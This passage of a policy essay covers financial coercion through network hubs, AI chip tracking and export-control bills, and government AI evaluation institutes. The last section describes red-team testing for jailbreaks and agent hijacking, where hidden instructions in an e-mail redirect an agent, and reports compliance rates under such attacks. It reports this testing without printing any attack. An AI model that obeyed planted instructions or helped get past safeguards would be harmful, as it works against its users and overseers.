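5. The government can bear the cost to itself. Europe wanted Russian gas, so it left Gazprombank connected, and Washington has not cut off China's largest banks.

Exclusion requires all five, but surveillance can work with fewer. A government that copies payment records doesn't interfere with the payments, so it does little damage to its own trade and gives users less reason to leave. It can also win over other governments by sharing what it finds, as the Treasury did with Europe.

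This list comes only from cases in which somebody used a hub as a weapon, so it would be easy to mistake common features for causes. Gazprombank and Bank of Kunlun, the exceptions within those cases, help a little because they faced the same governments as the banks that lost access. The Basel Committee's rules on bank capital also help. Russia still uses them, and nobody could stop it, because a country can copy a published rule without permission.

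### The internet as a test

A better test is a network that a government could have used to exclude others and mostly did not. Farrell and Newman chose the internet, which had hubs as clear as those in finance. About 300 undersea cables carried 97 percent of traffic between continents. By one estimate, which may be too high, 70 percent of the world's web traffic passed through data centres in northern Virginia.

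The United States made full use of this for surveillance. Under the PRISM programme, it could compel technology companies to hand over records about foreigners. It also had telecoms companies such as AT&T copy traffic from the cables and exchanges they ran. Michael Hayden, a former director of the National Security Agency, called it "a home game for us". European governments objected in public but relied on the intelligence Washington shared with them.

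Exclusion was rare. In the 1990s the Clinton administration decided to let internet companies largely regulate themselves. It gave control of domain names to ICANN, a private non-profit body, under a contract that left the US government an implicit veto. The Obama administration gave up that veto in 2016. When an American official asked Twitter in 2009 to postpone maintenance during protests in Iran, the request caused controversy, and the government did not publicly repeat it.

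Farrell and Newman attribute this restraint to missing institutions and to a belief that openness served American interests. The belief probably mattered more. They report that US sanctions law did apply to technology companies and that Washington wrote exceptions into it to keep Iranians online, so Washington already had the power to exclude them and chose not to use it.

Events since 2019 support the same conclusion. Amazon and other American companies closed the accounts of judges at the International Criminal Court because of ordinary sanctions under a 1977 law. The government had that law all along and used it this way after its view of its interests changed. Cutting a country off from the cables would be far harder than closing a few accounts, and the United States may still lack a suitable law or agency for it. The internet case therefore supports the condition about cost more strongly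 than the one about institutions. This makes coercion harder to predict, because an outsider can look up a law but has to guess what a future government will consider worthwhile.

### Does each use weaken the next?

If users stay in a network only while it benefits them, coercion should eventually drive them out. Farrell and Newman expect this to happen slowly. They cite China, which reconsidered its dependence on foreign chips after Washington cut the telecoms company ZTE off from American suppliers in 2018. They think losing allies would be more dangerous than losing rivals, because European governments have authority over important hubs and could credibly build others.

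Drezner agrees that a state can put its position at risk by abusing it, but he describes the attempts to replace the dollar as "fitful at best and feeble at worst". He also thinks a hub is easier to displace where a new invention could make it obsolete than where a competitor would first have to spend heavily on equipment.

China's leverage from rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics, has lasted longer than Drezner's account suggests. He gives China's withholding of them from Japan during a 2010 dispute as an example of coercion wearing out, and writes that it weakened China's leverage in the long run. Yet when China restricted rare-earth exports again in 2025, American manufacturers still depended on them, and resuming supplies became part of a trade truce. Other countries had had fifteen years to build mines and refineries but had not built enough. This was dependence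 on one supplier, which Drezner considers easier to escape than dependence on a network.

### The dollar in reserves and payments

People on both sides quote the dollar's share of central bank reserves, which the International Monetary Fund publishes every quarter. It has fallen from about 71 percent in 1999 to 56.70 percent in the second quarter of 2026, out of total reserves of $13.22 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Dollar’s Reserve Share Slips to 56.70% as Central Banks Expect More Gold* (2026). Econbrowser's *US Dollar Reserves, US-Iran War +1 Month* (2026) reports that the share had risen from 56.4 to 57.1 percent the quarter before. Central Banking's *Dollar’s share of foreign reserves fell slightly in Q2* (2026) attributes the latest fall to a rise in euro holdings.

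Changes this small mean little, because exchange rates can move the share even when no central bank has bought or sold anything. Kwende, Nephew and Sánchez-Muñoz (2025), in *Dollar’s Share of Reserves Held Steady in Second Quarter*, explain that the IMF measures all reserves in dollars. If a central bank holds $57 billion in dollars and $43 billion worth of euros, a 10 percent rise in the euro against the dollar increases the value of the euros to $47.3 billion and lowers the dollar share from 57 to under 55 percent.

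Central banks' plans look worse for the dollar than their holdings do. A survey of 90 central banks and wealth funds found for the first time that more of them planned to cut their dollar holdings over the next ten years than to raise them (Mann, 2026, *For the First Time, Central Banks Plan to Hold Fewer Dollars*). La Tribune's *Les banques centrales accélèrent leur diversification du dollar vers l’or et l’euro* (2026) reports that only 5 percent of reserve managers were considering adding dollars, compared with 16 percent for euros and 32 percent for gold. *Working group minutes* (Hinge, 2026) reports that central bankers were also looking at shares and emerging-market assets. Fear of sanctions is only one possible motive, alongside worry about American debt and trade policy.

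The reserve figures also leave out a lot of money. *De-reservification, Not De-dollarization* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) argues that governments have been accumulating dollars in state banks and pension funds instead of central banks. China's banks report $3.3 trillion in foreign assets, and about 70 percent of the commercial banks' offshore foreign-currency assets are in dollars. The last dollar share China disclosed for its official reserves was 55 percent, in 2019. Japan's main public pension fund has increased its foreign holdings from about $400 billion in 2014 to about $1 trillion.

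China has apparently also moved some of its official reserves from American custodians to European ones. The reserves stay in the same currency but come under European jurisdiction, which is a sensible precaution against Washington acting alone. The move offers no protection if Europe joins in, as it did when Russia's reserves at Euroclear were frozen. The dollars in China's state banks are no safer, because the Treasury can threaten those banks' accounts in New York.

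Payments are a more relevant measure for clearing than reserves. In 2025 the dollar accounted for roughly half the value of payments that banks sent over SWIFT, and the yuan for about 3 percent. The dollar was on one side of 89 percent of currency trades in April 2025, according to the Bank for International Settlements. SWIFT's figures leave out yuan payments that banks arrange entirely within China's own system, so they probably understate the yuan's use in trade with Russia and Iran.

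So far, then, the signs that coercion is wearing out appear mainly around the countries under sanctions, where Matvos and Neiman also found banks turning to the yuan. Repeated coercion may even strengthen the threat elsewhere. Chinese banks began refusing Russian payments within two months of the December 2023 order, probably because they had seen what the Treasury did to others. But each round also gives the target practice at evasion, and Iran now runs thousands of front companies.

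### What a dominant state can demand

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) model this dispute mathematically in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*. In the simplest version, one dominant state runs a global financial service, and every other country has a domestic alternative. Each service works better when more banks use it. Events happen in three steps.

1. Governments decide whether to tax or subsidise their own banks' use of each service.
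2. The dominant state makes each foreign bank an offer. The bank can comply with its demands or lose the global service.
3. The banks accept or refuse, and then do business.

Suppose a bank would earn 100 a year with the global service and 70 with only the domestic one. It will accept any demand that costs it up to 30, whether that means paying a fee or dropping Iranian clients. In symbols, if *V* is what it earns with access, *V*₀ what it earns without, and *T* the cost of complying, it accepts when

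*V* − *T* ≥ *V*₀

The most the dominant state can demand is therefore *V* − *V*₀. It can raise this limit by improving its own service or by making the alternative worse, for instance by pressing banks to use the domestic service less. The bank's government wants to lower the limit, and can do so by building up the domestic service. If the bank could then earn 85 without the global service, the limit would fall from 30 to 15.

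### Why countries may pull apart too far

A government that defends itself this way does not bear all of the harm it causes. If Thailand steers its banks away from the global service, the service becomes less useful to banks in Kenya. Thailand ignores that loss, and Kenya has less reason to stay with the service. Clayton and colleagues call this a "fragmentation doom loop".

In the simplest version of the model, every government bars the global service completely. The dominant state would have taken the whole benefit of using it anyway, so a country loses nothing by giving it up and gains a stronger domestic service. All the countries end up worse off than they would be without coercion or the need to prepare for it. The dominant state also loses its power, because it has nothing left to withhold.

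Clayton and colleagues accept that complete fragmentation is extreme, and their more general model predicts only a tendency toward it. Much depends on the assumption that the dominant state takes everything it can. If it could credibly promise to take only a small fixed share of what banks earn with access, other countries would keep using the service and both sides would gain. A state might therefore benefit from international rules that bind only itself. But such a promise is hard to make credible, especially after the United States withdrew from the Iran deal.

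### A worked example

Clayton and colleagues also derive a formula for the loss a dominant state can threaten. They define power as the logarithm of *V* minus the logarithm of *V*₀. The part that comes from finance is

Power = *β*/(1 − *β*) × *s* × 1/(1 − *ς*) × ln[1 − *f* + *f*(1 − *ω*)^((*ς* − 1)/(*σ* − 1))]

Here *s* is the share of producers' spending on inputs that goes to financial services, *f* is the foreign part of that financial spending, and *ω* is the share of the foreign part that the dominant state controls. The other three numbers come from the paper. *β* is 0.8 and describes returns to scale. *σ* is 1.78 and measures how easily one foreign country's services can replace another's. *ς* is half of that, 0.89, and measures how easily domestic services can replace foreign ones.

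In an invented country, *s* is 5 percent, *f* is 20 percent, and the dominant state controls 90 percent of the foreign services.

1. The exponent is (0.89 − 1)/(1.78 − 1) = −0.141.
2. 1 − *ω* is 0.1, and 0.1 to the power −0.141 is 1.384.
3. The bracket is 0.8 + 0.2 × 1.384 = 1.077, and its natural logarithm is 0.0739.
4. Power is 4 × 0.05 × (1/0.11) × 0.0739 = 0.134.

Producers in this country would lose about 12.6 percent of their profits if the dominant state cut them off. Profits are about a fifth of national income in the model, so the country would lose roughly 2.5 percent of its income. Repeating the calculation for other shares gives these results.

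| Share of foreign financial services controlled | Power | Profits lost if cut off |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.305 | 26.3% |
| 90% | 0.134 | 12.6% |
| 80% | 0.090 | 8.6% |
| 50% | 0.037 | 3.6% |
| 10% | 0.005 | 0.5% |

When the dominant state's share drops from 90 to 80 percent, it loses a ninth of its market and a third of its power. The newcomer gains very little of that power, because with 10 percent of the market it can threaten only half a percent of profits. A country can therefore become much safer by moving a small part of its business, without becoming dependent on another state. The dominant state in this example still has two-thirds of its power, enough to frighten most banks, although Clayton and colleagues call the loss of power from such a drop "enormous".

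They estimate, using 2019 data, that the United States and its allies control more than 80 or 90 percent of the foreign financial services that many countries buy. American power therefore now lies on the steep part of the curve, but only if the euro area, Britain, Japan and the other allies act with the United States. These figures support Farrell and Newman's worry about losing allies. China's power comes almost entirely from manufacturing.

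The formula probably exaggerates how easily a small rival can reduce American power, because it classifies services by the provider's country and so treats a Chinese bank as an alternative to an American one. But a provider that needs dollars, such as Ping An Bank, is only a partial alternative. The estimates of how easily customers can switch financial services are also uncertain, and the model groups messaging, clearing and lending together.

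### Objections to the theory

Drezner's most important objection is that weaponized interdependence makes coercion more common without making it more successful. A state that controls a hub needs fewer allies, loses less from its own sanctions and has little reason to fear that a rival will rescue the target, so it is tempted to coerce more often, against friends as well as enemies. But targets still give in for the same reasons as before, such as when the demands are clear and they expect little further conflict. A government that expects to face the same opponent again will resist, because any concession would leave it weaker next time.

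The cases mostly bear this out. Washington usually changed what banks and companies did, including those of its European allies, but rarely got what it wanted from the target government. Farrell and Newman can reply that their theory is about who can impose costs, and that doing so is useful even if the target never gives in, since a poorer opponent can buy fewer weapons. That answer is only partly satisfactory, because they also list forcing policy changes among the things a state can do with a hub.

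Another criticism, made in *Economic Power in International Trade* (2026), is that writers on dependence, including Farrell and Newman, have measured it by trade flows without calculating how well a country could replace what it lost. This is slightly unfair to Farrell and Newman, who argue that trade flows between two countries miss the power of a hub. But they also did not calculate how well banks could replace SWIFT or the dollar. Matvos and Neiman's maps of bank accounts and Clayton and colleagues' formula fill part of that gap, and both show the concentration that the theory predicts.

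The theory also seems to give private firms too small a role to explain the cases. Farrell and Newman treat companies mainly as the builders of hubs, which states then use. But companies' own judgments about risk determined how far the coercion spread. HSBC refused lawful Iranian business that the US Secretary of State was encouraging, and ProcoliX left the International Criminal Court before the United States had sanctioned it.

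In *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion*, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) examine why a dominant state would press foreign firms when it could press their governments. They argue that a firm considers only its own cost of complying, which may be much smaller than the value of its compliance to the dominant state. A European bank that drops an Iranian client loses some fees but does not consider the damage to European diplomacy, as its government would. A dominant state that presses the government instead gives up some of this advantage, but the government may be able to influence domestic firms that the dominant state cannot easily threaten.

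This supports Farrell and Newman to some extent, since it makes firms' choices part of how a hub gives a state power. But it does not let a government predict how far frightened firms will pull back, or whether they will return when it wants them to. The Treasury faced this problem when it needed a bank to transfer $25 million to North Korea.

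## Tracking AI chips: location checks and compute registries

Banks had relied on SWIFT for more than two decades before the US Treasury began searching its records. With AI chips, governments are already arguing over who should control the tracking while engineers are still working out how to do it. The main proposal is a compute registry, a record of who holds advanced AI chips, how many and where. No international registry exists, and the US government and Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's advanced AI chips, hold the existing pieces of one.

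### Why researchers want to count chips

Developers train the largest AI models on tens of thousands of chips at once. If governments agreed to limit these training runs, or to let each other inspect them, they would need to know where the chips were. Otherwise a country could open one data centre to inspectors and train its model in another.

Rough arithmetic shows how a registry would help. An agreement might require inspection of any training run above 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might get 40 percent of that.

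1. In 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, one chip does 0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 7.8 million operations, which is about 3.1 × 10²¹.
2. Dividing 10²⁶ by that figure gives about 32,000 chips.

A company with 1,000 H100s would need almost eight years to reach the limit. Inspectors with a complete registry could therefore ignore most owners and monitor the few with enough chips to reach it much sooner. They would have to lower the chip count that triggers monitoring as chips got faster, and check for developers who split a training run between several sites.

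### What a registry would record

The most detailed recent proposal, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), has the narrower purpose of helping the United States enforce its own export controls. It suggests that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency in charge of those controls, keep a central list of chips' serial numbers and owners. It adds that the same methods could later help monitor international agreements on AI.

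BIS already has some of this information. Export filings and licence applications list quantities and buyers, but they show the total that companies have shipped over time, not what a data centre holds today. BIS requires inventory logs and twice-yearly reports only from a special class of approved data centres. Many chips also pass through server builders, distributors and small resellers before they reach the user. Nvidia is not liable for what happens after a resale unless it knew that the reseller planned to divert the chips.

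A list built from American exports would be a poor basis for a treaty because it would leave out chips that stay in the United States and chips that China makes for itself. China would be very unlikely to accept a system in which the United States counted other countries' chips but not its own. Even for American exports, Avellar and Grunewald expect that some foreign governments will not help track chips resold from their territory.

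Somebody also has to check the entries. Avellar and Grunewald compare several ways to do this.

| Method | How it works | Main weakness | Their rating of its effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export documents | Auditors trace a sample of chips from the maker to the data centre | Companies can forge papers | Low |
| On-site inspection | Inspectors read serial numbers in the data centre | High cost, and owners can set up fake equipment | High |
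| Video inspection | Fixed cameras or staff show inspectors the chips | Owners can stage the scene or fake the video with AI | Medium |
| Random returns | The owner must quickly send in chips that BIS picks from the registry | Owners can swap serial numbers | High |
| Delay-based check | Trusted servers time the chip's replies | It works only once the chip is installed and online | High |

Even physical inspections can fail. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the scheme involved putting manufacturers' labels and serial-number stickers on non-working replica servers to pass them off as equipment already sent to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to test whether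 the equipment runs.

Random returns would make this kind of deception harder. BIS would pick chips at random and give the owner a day or two to ship them to a nearby US embassy, consulate or trade office. If a company has secretly sold 5 percent of its chips, a request for 60 chips has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one that is gone, since 0.95⁶⁰ is about 0.05. The result is nearly the same whether the company owns 10,000 chips or 100,000.

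Avellar and Grunewald expect these requests to add little to ordinary repairs, which replaced about 0.45 percent of the chips a year in one American fleet. Their expectation holds for a company with 100,000 chips, which would replace about 450 a year anyway. A company with 10,000 would replace only about 45, so a single round of 60 requests would more than double the work. The burden would therefore be heaviest for small owners, even though they matter least to an agreement on large training runs.

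A registry could also miss chips that nobody declared. Avellar and Grunewald note that nuclear inspectors, who relied heavily on facility visits, failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Chip inspectors would have one advantage, because few companies make advanced chips. If those companies reported every serial number, inspectors would at least know which chips were missing.

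### How a delay-based location check works

Signals take time to travel, so a chip that responds quickly to a trusted computer, called a landmark server, must be near it. For example, a landmark server in Singapore could check a chip that its owner has registered at a data centre in Johor, in southern Malaysia.

1. The server sends the chip a random number it has never used before.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. The signature identifies the chip, and the new number stops anyone from replaying an old answer.
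3. The server measures a round trip of 4 milliseconds.
4. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. The signal had at most 2 milliseconds in each direction, so the chip is no more than 400 kilometres away.

As a formula,

greatest possible distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Hainan, in China's far south, is about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so an answer from there would take at least 20 milliseconds. The 4-millisecond reply rules out Hainan and everything beyond it. A smuggler could leave an ordinary computer in Johor to answer for the chip, but without the secret key that computer would have to forward the number to China and wait for the answer. Radio signals travel faster than light in fibre, at nearly 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a cautious inspector would set the limit at 600 kilometres, which still excludes China.

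A slow reply proves much less. If the answer takes 30 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 3,000 kilometres away, perhaps in Shenzhen, or it could be in Johor on a slow network. The time the chip spends signing is included in the delay, and each extra millisecond adds 100 kilometres to the possible range. Inspectors would have to treat a slow reply as only a reason to investigate, because an honest owner with a bad connection would produce the same result as a smuggler.

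Using several landmarks narrows the area, since the chip must be within range of all of them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a version that still works if an attacker controls some of the landmarks. The best accuracy is about 20 miles, according to a Georgetown University estimate reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but maybe not Johor from Singapore, which is just across a narrow strait.

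Avellar and Grunewald warn that smugglers could use private fibre and fast connections to make a chip seem closer to a landmark than it is. This would work against a system that estimates distance from typical internet delays, but not against the calculation above, which assumes the fastest possible route. To defeat that calculation, a smuggler would have to extract the chip's secret key or take over the landmark servers.

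The location check would be cheap. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the landmarks. They think companies could have the check working in about a year, and someone has already built a crude version for the H100. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives a longer estimate of two to four years.

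For an agreement on training runs, the bigger limitation is that a location check doesn't show who is using the chip. A company in Beijing can rent chips in Johor over the internet, and the check will still show the chips where they should be. Inspectors would also need the cloud company's records of who had rented how much computing power.

### The H20 dispute

China objected to chip tracking before any law required it. Nvidia designed the H20, a weaker chip, for sale in China under US export controls. In April 2025 the United States began requiring a licence for those sales. Export Compliance Daily (2025) reported that Nvidia expected a charge of up to $5.5 billion on H20 stock and purchase commitments, but did not say how much of it came from the licence requirement. In July the United States said it would grant licences.

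On 31 July China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20. The regulator pointed out that US lawmakers wanted exported chips to carry tracking features, and said American experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote shut-off technology as mature. The lawmakers had introduced the Chip Security Act that May. The regulator gave no public technical evidence that the H20 could be tracked or shut off remotely.

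Nvidia replied within a week that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" (Export Compliance Daily, 2025), arguing that hackers could exploit such features. The company was addressing Beijing as well as American commentators, some of whom had suggested building kill switches into exported chips.

Nvidia sold about $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter that ended in April 2025, but about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October, after US licences had become available. The summons was only one possible reason for the drop. Chinese officials were also urging companies to buy Chinese chips, and the accusation suited that policy. The US government had asked for a share of the revenue, and buyers had just seen it stop the sales without warning. Nvidia blamed geopolitics and Chinese competition.

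Still, the dispute shows how an American proposal can affect trade before it becomes law. The Treasury's proposed rule against Banco Delta Asia had a similar effect in 2005, when frightened depositors withdrew their money. In the H20's case, the proposal gave the Chinese government a publicly defensible reason to discourage purchases it may have wanted to discourage anyway. Even an honest denial from Nvidia could not remove the suspicion, because a buyer cannot easily prove that a chip with billions of transistors has no hidden feature.

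A few months later, Nvidia did release software that can indicate which country a chip is in. The software, Fleet Intelligence, was announced in December 2025 and also lets customers monitor their chips. Customers chose whether to install it, so it was not the secret backdoor that Nvidia had denied.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require some form of tracking. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, lists three ways to comply.

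1. Someone inspects the data centre.
2. The company attests to where its chips are.
3. The chip signals its location when it comes online.

The third is the strictest. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, counts about four options in the committee's text and explains that any one is enough and that the Commerce Department chooses which. The law could therefore lead to a signal from every exported chip or to little more than extra paperwork.

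Rehman, who has no legal training, also noticed that the bill calls for "periodic" audits. Owners who can predict an inspection can move chips beforehand. The Commerce Department could fix this by making inspections random, but the quoted text doesn't require this. The text gives the department up to a year to introduce the requirement, which would apply to chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The rule apparently wouldn't cover a chip already installed abroad unless it was moved.

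In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, a US trade group that includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, told *MIT Technology Review* that Nvidia's representatives had privately reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked about it.

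Foster wants the bill to pass, so his memory of a private conversation is not strong evidence by itself. But Nvidia's actions since then fit his account. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. The software already covered more than 100,000 chips and lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits.

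The industry had a stronger argument when it called the technology untested, because smugglers have had little reason so far to attack a tool that customers install by choice. Voltgrid News adds that Fleet Intelligence relies on signed reports from the chips, which only Nvidia's two newest generations support. It also says a well-resourced opponent could make a chip appear to be somewhere it is allowed. Inspections, however, are feasible and already happen, since Nvidia checks chips at customers' sites after delivery.

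### The December 2026 defence bill

Congress had not passed the Chip Security Act by 4 December 2026. The bill's supporters were trying to attach it and two other chip measures to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that authorises military spending.

| Measure | What it would do |
|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sent abroad |
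| AI Overwatch Act | Ban sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months, restrict Chinese companies' remote use of such chips, and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips |
| MATCH Act | Restrict sales and servicing of chip-making machines from companies such as ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan, giving partner countries 150 days to adopt similar controls |

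*Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) had already reported in July on a move to put all three into the defence bill. The House passed its own version of the bill that month by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). In November, after a spy scandal involving Nvidia, House Speaker Mike Johnson said there was growing agreement on limiting chip exports to China (Reuters, in The Korea Times, 2026, *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction*).

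On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the chip measures for the first time. Politico called this a "significant endorsement", as quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed, and that the final text of the defence bill could appear within days. Congress was still considering the legislation that day, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026).

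The measures have a good chance of becoming law, since Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. But lawmakers removed a similar measure, the Gain AI Act, from the 2025 defence bill after Nvidia lobbied against it with the White House's backing. None of the three will be law until both chambers approve the same text and the president signs it.

### Knowing, refusing and disabling

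People arguing about chip tracking often conflate three government powers: knowing where a chip is, blocking a company from selling it, and disabling it after the sale.

| Power | What it requires | Does it exist in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing where a chip is | Records, inspections or a location check | In part, through BIS filings, site visits and Fleet Intelligence |
| Refusing to sell it | A law that makes exports depend on a licence | Yes, and the United States uses it regularly |
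| Disabling it | A chip that stops on command, in the wrong place or without a valid licence | Nvidia denies that its chips can do this, and no public evidence contradicts it |

Knowledge is still patchy. 100,000 chips is a small share of the millions of data-centre chips Nvidia sells each year. Nvidia has not said when the rule for neoclouds takes effect, what happens to companies that refuse, or whether BIS will receive the data outside audits. If BIS received a constant feed, its access would resemble the Treasury's access to SWIFT records, and an American company's software would have created a panopticon effect.

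The power to refuse sales is by far the most developed, and Washington has changed how it uses this power several times. In December 2025, eight months after restricting the H20, President Trump said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers for a 25 percent fee. Fox Business' *Trump administration greenlights Nvidia AI chip exports to China* describes the rules that followed, which replaced a general policy of refusal with case-by-case review. Newsday noted that the rules left out the newer Blackwell and Rubin chips. By December 2026 Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s, though according to Faisal it had earned $2.4 billion from selling less advanced chips in China in the latest quarter.

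Disabling chips would take away the use of hardware a customer had already paid for, much as the EU's freeze took away Russia's use of reserves already held at Euroclear. A buyer has much more to fear from disabling than from a refused sale, which leaves it with the chips it already has, and so has more reason to choose a slower Chinese chip.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* discusses chips that could determine their own location and restrict themselves in a country under export controls. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers a more general device called the FlexHEG, a secure processor that would enforce agreed rules on the chip. A strong enough FlexHEG would make location checks unnecessary, because the rules would hold wherever the chip was. An exporter that controlled the rules alone would have a kill switch,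 but both sides of an agreement might welcome the device if each could inspect its design and neither could change the rules without the other.

Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, with a check before the chip can connect. Depending on the bill's details, a government might then be able to stop a chip by withholding the licence, without sending any command. This would take the United States from tracking chips to controlling their use, which China in 2025 accused Nvidia of making possible.

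A cloud company can already cut off a customer who rents chips by closing the account at once, which has nearly the same effect as disabling the chips. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that new US rules on remote access apply to Malaysia and Singapore, and Nvidia says it is applying them worldwide. A Chinese developer that rents chips in Johor, Malaysia, could lose access to them through an order to the cloud company, even if the chips have no kill switch.

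## AI evaluations and the government institutes that run them

Governments could use a chip registry to see who is able to train a large model, but not what the finished model can do. For that they need AI evaluations, structured tests of a model's abilities or behavior. The results can themselves be dangerous, because testers who find that a model can break into a company's network may end up with a working method of breaking in.

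### What evaluators receive and produce

Suppose an AI company asks a government institute to check a new model for cyber risks before release.

1. The company gives the institute early access. It may include a version with some safeguards switched off, so that refusals don't hide what the model can do.
2. The testers set the model tasks, such as attacking a simulated corporate network. They also look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do things its developer wants it to refuse.
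3. The institute sends the company its scores, the jailbreaks that worked and advice on what to fix.
4. The company decides whether to release the model.

By step 3, the institute knows how capable the next generation of models is and how to get past its safeguards. A score reveals little, but a working jailbreak or attack is useful to anyone who obtains it.

Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, so anyone can download and test these models without asking permission. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, while the strongest American ones are not. The US government therefore learns little about Chinese models that others could not find out, but it learns a lot about unreleased American ones.

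### The institutes and their network

Britain founded the first government institute, the AI Safety Institute, in November 2023, around the time of an international summit at Bletchley Park. The United States set up its own inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily agreed to give the US institute access to major new models before and after release.

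Both institutes dropped "safety" from their names in 2025. In February the British one became the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and said it would focus on threats such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, not bias or free speech. In June the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It still tests for dangerous abilities, but the Commerce Department also told it to assess "adversary" AI systems and to guard American companies against burdensome foreign regulation. Those tasks make it harder for other countries to see CAISI as neutral.

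An international network of institutes first met in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. NIST now calls it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science. In its first joint exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from the US company Meta. In 2025, a larger group tested AI agents in several languages for risks such as fraud and leaks of private data.

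This work mostly concerns methods, which any country can copy once the network publishes them, as with the Basel Committee's rules on bank capital.

China attended the Bletchley summit but was not a founding member of the network. In February 2025 several Chinese universities and research institutes presented a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, to represent China in international discussions. It is a coalition of existing organisations rather than a single government laboratory like the British institute.

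### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

CAISI published its first large evaluation of Chinese models on 30 September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark and solved over 20 percent more tasks in software engineering and cybersecurity.

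DeepSeek did much worse on security. Under a common jailbreak, its most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent reads, such as an e-mail. Agents running on the same DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely to follow the attacker's instructions as agents running on leading American models.

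CAISI has since tested several newer Chinese models.

| Model | Published | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot AI) | December 2025 | Best Chinese model at its release, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | About eight months behind the best American models |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | July 2026 | Probably the best open-weight model at its release, and about level with GPT-5.2 from December 2025 |
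| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI), tested jointly with the UK | July 2026 | Better at cyberattacks than GLM-5.2, but far behind the best American models |

The figure of eight months comes from a statistical method that psychologists developed for exams. It gives every model an ability score and every task a difficulty score on the same scale, choosing the scores that best explain which models solved which tasks. On the scale that CAISI (2026) used for DeepSeek V4, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so

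chance of success = 1 / (1 + 10^((difficulty − ability)/400))

DeepSeek V4 scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260. On a task of difficulty 800, DeepSeek V4 would succeed half the time, Opus 4.6 about 76 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93 percent. CAISI found that the earlier American model closest to DeepSeek's level was GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

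### Whether the measurements were sound

The results on general ability look sound. CAISI chose its benchmarks for DeepSeek V4 in advance, so it could not pick the ones that made DeepSeek look bad. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's own published scores to check that it was running the model properly. The research group Epoch AI, using different data, estimated around the start of 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023.

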